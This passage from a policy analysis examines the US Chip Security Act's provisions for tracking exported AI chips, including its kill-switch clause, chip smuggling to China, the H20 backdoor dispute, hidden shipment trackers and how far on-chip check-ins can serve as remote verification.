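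As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its defence bill by October and that the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, and that congressional leaders expected to release the final package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though its final wording could differ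 from the June text. If the June deadlines stay and the bill is signed in mid-December, Commerce would have to send Congress a plan by July 2027 and impose the first requirements by December 2027. Stronger features might not arrive until the end of 2030.

### What the clause on kill switches does

One clause of the Chip Security Act provides that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch that would let someone abroad disable the chip. The clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch, and a neighbouring clause preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers. In defending the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the clause by arguing that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

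Still, the clause is a real concession. The original bill required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this as a possible way to slow chips down or shut them off. By June 2026, the bill no longer required that study or one on verifying chips' workloads.

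Critics also fear that mandatory mechanisms would give attackers new ways into a chip. The risk depends on the mechanism. Firmware that only signs a random number gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than firmware that accepts a shutdown command. Both versions of the bill require Commerce to examine whether stronger features would introduce new vulnerabilities and to estimate the cost of defeating those features on a large scale. That estimate would be valuable to any verifier, since the FlexHEG designers could not estimate what it would cost a state to break their enclosures, though they thought states probably could. Commerce may put the estimate in a classified annex.

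Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsors the Act, wants to go further. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that he first planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator, with a check before the chip could connect. Foreign buyers would therefore be taking a risk if they relied on the present clause to last.

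### Smuggling and feasibility

Supporters of the Act argue that the government cannot keep up with smuggling by other means. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 33,000 chips. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, cited earlier, averages about 56,000 a quarter. Neither figure can be exact, but both indicate a large trade. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent years saying there was no evidence of smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

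Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. That supports the case for tighter enforcement, but location checks would help only with the smuggled chips. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with remote access and would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account, published on 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he told the magazine that Nvidia's representatives had answered questions about technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do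 this" but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, but public evidence supports it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia had already confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could indicate which country a chip was in. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia required foreign neoclouds to use the software.

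The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Nvidia can locate chips whose owners run its software and keep the chips connected, but nobody has shown that it can locate chips held by a state that blocks the network or steals keys. The association's word "infeasible" is too strong for chips held by commercial buyers but reasonable for those held by a hostile state, a case the Act doesn't specifically address.

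### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower accelerator, so that it could sell it in China under US export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume those sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

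Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. In a statement the following week, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes, it said "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that hackers and hostile states could also exploit any deliberate weakness.

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres would have to use domestic AI chips.

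The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Its worry about future chips had a firmer basis, because the bill then before Congress still included the study on modifying smuggled chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, had added the clause on kill switches two weeks before the summons. However, the committee didn't approve a rewritten bill until the following March.

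Nvidia could not easily have settled the matter, because it is hard to prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Gu and colleagues found unexplained register fields in the H100. These are not evidence of a backdoor, but a suspicious host state has no way to rule one out.

Security was probably not Beijing's only motive. Telling state-funded data centres to buy domestic chips also helps Chinese chip makers, whatever the H20 contains. Chinese developers have kept using American hardware that they rented abroad or obtained through smugglers, even though smuggled Nvidia chips would have the same secret shutdown feature as any others, if one existed. FDD Action cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

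In January 2026, Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of the faster H200 to China and began reviewing them case by case, according to the legal site Lawfare. Faisal writes that by December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

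China's public objections also changed. In July 2026, after news that the three bills would be added to the Senate's defence bill, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, Liu Chang, accused the United States of politicising trade and damaging global supply chains. The statement, as quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), doesn't mention backdoors. All three bills aim to deny China technology, so Beijing would have reason to oppose them even if it were certain that Nvidia's chips contained nothing hidden.

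### Trackers hidden in the boxes

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought buyers might divert to China. Its sources described trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, investigators had put a large tracker on the shipping boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. They wanted to build criminal cases against smugglers. American investigators had used similar devices for decades.

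Unlike the pings in the Chip Security Act, which rely on the chip, these trackers are separate devices with their own power and radio. They can therefore report while a server is in a crate, when a chip cannot answer a challenge. But they are useful only while smugglers don't know which shipments contain them, and Reuters found that some resellers already looked for trackers and removed them. A tracker that was still in place on arrival would probably lose contact inside a data centre, where satellite signals hardly reach, and it could not show what the chips were computing.

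### Three tests of remote monitoring

A distant seismometer or a satellite has three advantages over a monitoring device inside the host's territory: the host can't reach it, doesn't have to do anything for the evidence to arrive, and has difficulty degrading the evidence unnoticed. The table shows whether consensual check-ins, mandatory check-ins and hidden telemetry from chips share these advantages. A check-in is consensual if the owner can stop it without penalty, as neoclouds could before Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory, and mandatory if a law or supplier imposes it. Hidden telemetry is data that a device sends without the owner's knowledge.

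| Method | Sensor beyond the host's reach? | Evidence without any act by the host? | Can the host degrade it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or distant seismometer | Yes | Yes | Partly, by muffling or scattering the activity |
| Consensual check-in | No | No | Not by blocking it, but perhaps by forgery |
| Mandatory check-in | No | By default, if the chip is online and answers automatically | Not by blocking it, but perhaps by forgery |
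| Hidden telemetry | No | Yes, until the host finds or blocks it | Yes |

A host state has physical access to everything on a chip in its territory, so it can interfere with any verification mechanism there. The landmark server that times the chip's response may be abroad, but the key that signs the response is in the host's building. Making check-ins mandatory would not change this. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over exporters, chip designers and others in the supply chain, but a foreign government can order its own operators not to comply. A hidden sensor would be equally open to tampering once someone found it.

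The best argument for mandatory check-ins is that an automatic check-in continues until the host stops it, whereas an inspection can't happen until the host admits the inspector. Many hosts would hesitate to stop the check-ins. A cloud company with foreign customers has to keep its machines online, and a government that blocked the check-ins would have to explain why. But check-ins continue by default only if the firmware answers by itself, which is not how Avellar and Grunewald's scheme or Fleet Intelligence works. A military laboratory with no outside connection would send no check-ins.

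It is much harder for a host to degrade evidence from check-ins unnoticed than evidence from hidden telemetry. The verifier expects an answer from every declared chip, so it will notice if the host blocks one, and a time limit exposes deliberate delay. To deceive the verifier unnoticed, the host would have to forge answers, for example with a stolen key, which is much harder than unplugging a cable.

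If a hidden tracker goes silent, the verifier may not know whether its battery died, a thick wall blocked its signal or a smuggler tampered with it. A smuggler could also move the tracker to another lorry and send it to the approved warehouse in Kuala Lumpur while the servers went to Shenzhen. Investigators would receive accurate locations for the tracker and wrongly conclude that the servers were in Kuala Lumpur. A check-in resists this trick because the response must be produced with the chip's own key.

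Hidden telemetry inside the chip would be harder to remove than a tracker in a box, but it would still need the host's electricity and probably its network. It could be concealed in declared check-ins, because Simmons showed that a valid signature can carry a secret message. The elliptic-curve signatures that Nvidia uses in part of its certificate system allow this. If each signature hid 32 bytes and 100,000 chips answered once a day, the fleet could leak about three megabytes a day, enough for many passwords or several long documents. There is no evidence that Nvidia does this. The host could limit the leak by allowing fewer check-ins, or end it by blocking them.

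On-chip features are therefore not remote monitoring. Mandatory check-ins come closest because they can provide evidence until the host stops them, which it can always do. Hidden telemetry would also come close, but it would make every declared feature suspect. The H20 dispute shows that a government can turn against a chip on suspicion alone, so a verifier who relies on declared check-ins has good reason to avoid secret ones.

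### Consent at the moment of purchase

One view is that built-in features make verification less dependent on consent, because inspectors need permission for every visit, while automatic reporting by a chip requires consent only at purchase. The opposing view is that only the timing of consent has changed, since the host can refuse to buy the chips.

The first view is right about daily practice. A Malaysian cloud company that installs Nvidia's software doesn't decide each day whether to let Washington know where its chips are. But neither view fully accounts for check-ins, because the host can withdraw its consent after the purchase and keep the chips. Consent at purchase binds the host only if something built into the chip, such as an expiring licence or a sealed enclosure, penalises the host for withdrawing later. The Act's sponsors chose not to require anything of that kind. A seller can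 still refuse the next order, and Nvidia now uses this pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

How freely a host can refuse depends on its alternatives. Let *V* be the extra value of American chips over the best alternative, *L* the loss if a foreign power used them to spy on the host or shut them down, and *q* the host's estimate of the probability that this will happen. A host that weighs only these should refuse to buy when

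*q* × *L* > *V*.

If *L* is ten times *V*, a 10 percent suspicion is enough to justify refusal. If better domestic chips halve *V*, 5 percent is enough. The loss would be greater for a ministry than for a video-game company, which fits the reported Chinese advice to avoid the H20, especially in government work.

China can refuse licensed chips, but it would lose much of its potential supply. Lawfare calculates that the January 2026 rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what its own factories were expected to produce that year. On those figures, refusing every licensed chip would leave China with about a third of the supply it could otherwise have had, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Most other countries cannot make advanced accelerators at all, so they have to choose between accepting the supplier's terms, including tracking, and having no chips.

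States can also object to the Act on grounds of sovereignty. It would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any manner it considers appropriate, and keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, so the United States would verify chips in other countries without having its own verified. That is normal for an export control, but a treaty between rivals would need both sides to report. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. It might help, but it would cover only one side's exports.

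A host can also use its own laws to resist. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A government could argue that location records fall under such a law, and companies would then have to break either that law or US rules. The June amendment addresses this conflict by directing Commerce to be flexible in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws. This could help honest operators in Europe, but it might also give an uncooperative host a legal excuse to delay.

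Because buyers may turn to other suppliers, the June amendment would also require Commerce to assess foreign chips every year. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers could not deal with large numbers of untracked foreign chips. The waiver implies that tracking works only while buyers have no good alternative. A host that made its own accelerators would also choose their keys and approve their firmware. Unless it agreed to build in verification features that outsiders could trust, it could withhold chip-based evidence without breaking any seal or blocking any connection.
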